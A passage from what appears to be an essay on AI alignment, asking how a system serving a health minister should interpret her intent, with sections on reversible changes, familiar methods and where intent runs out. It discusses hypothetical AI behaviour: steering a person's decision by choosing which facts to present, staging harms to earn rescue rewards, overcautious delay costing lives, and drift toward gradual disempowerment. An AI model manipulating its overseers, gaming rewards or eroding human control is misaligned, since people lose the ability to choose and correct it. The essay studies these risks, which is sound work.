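Asking also fails when the person can't understand the question, as with the ants. Even when she can, the formula assumes she already has an intent that the question can uncover. When the minister decides about the genetic change, she is making a fresh choice in Hart's sense. That is legitimate if she chooses freely. But the system picks which facts to mention and in what order, so it may largely determine her answer. Even an honest system would have no neutral way to present the choice if every order of facts favoured one answer.

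### Keeping changes reversible

Another policy is to choose the reading that is easiest to undo. The system could offer better screening, which a later minister can cancel, instead of making the genetic change. This policy requires no theory of what she meant, and it preserves her chance to correct the system, which Wiener considered very important.

Delaying out of caution can also do irreversible harm. If a permanent treatment would save 100,000 lives a year and the system holds it back for three years, 300,000 people die whom it could have saved. Whether the caution was justified depends on how bad the treatment might have turned out to be, which nobody knows.

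The policy also needs a standard for what counts as undoing something. Suppose the system gives everyone a drug that prevents cancer and makes them placid. They can stop taking it at any time, and the body recovers within a week, but hardly anyone taking it wants to stop. The change is chemically reversible, but perhaps people can't reverse it in practice. Whether it should count as reversible depends on which features of people's lives matter most to them, so the system again has to interpret their wishes.

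### Keeping to familiar uses

The system could instead use only methods the minister would recognise as normal ways to fight cancer, such as surgery, vaccination and research on known kinds of drug. This is probably the safest of the three policies in the short term, because people have already settled many of the arguments about those methods.

Restricting such a system to actions people can recognise removes most of the benefit of having it. In one of Conitzer's memoirs, humans may act on their knowledge of disease only in ways that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but are forbidden to make an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer allows that some people would accept that limit for themselves, and they might reasonably do so, provided they admit what they are giving up.

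Familiar actions can also add up to an unfamiliar result. Conitzer suggests that humans limited to redirecting ants might redirect them towards anteaters to earn the reward for rescuing them at the last minute. A faithful system wouldn't do this, but it could still go wrong through scale. It is normal for a doctor to advise a patient to change her habits, but a system that gives skilful, personal advice to every citizen every day may reshape a whole culture, even though each conversation would look normal to the minister.

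### When intent runs out

Suppose the system introduces the genetic change, and the minister is appalled. She complains that it ignored what she meant. Her deputy thinks it badly extended her aim of longer lives to a case she had never considered. They agree about what the system did and about everything she had thought beforehand, so neither can point to a further fact that proves the other wrong.

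Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, explains why such arguments are hard to settle. "Intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless people specify the relevant one beforehand, they can describe almost any harm as unintended afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later severely damaged society, someone judging only by consequences could call that system misaligned, even though it had done what everyone wanted at the time. He recommends judging by what people intended in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what was knowable when someone acted. That is fair to the system, but intentions fixed in advance don't cover cases that nobody foresaw.

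This makes it harder to maintain that catastrophe requires a literal optimiser. The system's design can still show whether it was one, because a literal optimiser would have introduced the genetic change whatever the minister had wanted. But a system might use everything there is to know about her wishes, find that they don't determine what to do, and extend them in a disastrous way. That system would not be a literal optimiser, so if it caused a catastrophe, the literalness premise would be false.

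Following intent also looks less like a complete solution. Assistance games assume that the human's utility already exists for the machine to learn. But if the minister's wishes are unsettled, even perfect knowledge of them doesn't determine the choice. It then depends on something else, such as a habit from training, a default the developers chose, or a rule like preferring reversible options.

The danger this adds depends on which catastrophes are among the unsettled cases. Hart thought that people can safely ban killing in advance because so few circumstances change their minds about it. The same is surely true of human extinction for nearly everyone who gives a system instructions, so a system that caused it to improve the cancer figures would have gone against a definite intention. Permanent loss of control is less clear. People disagree about how many decisions they should hand to machines,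 and they may become more willing to do so as they get used to it. A system told to improve public health could therefore contribute to gradual disempowerment without ever reaching a point that the minister had definitely meant to rule out.
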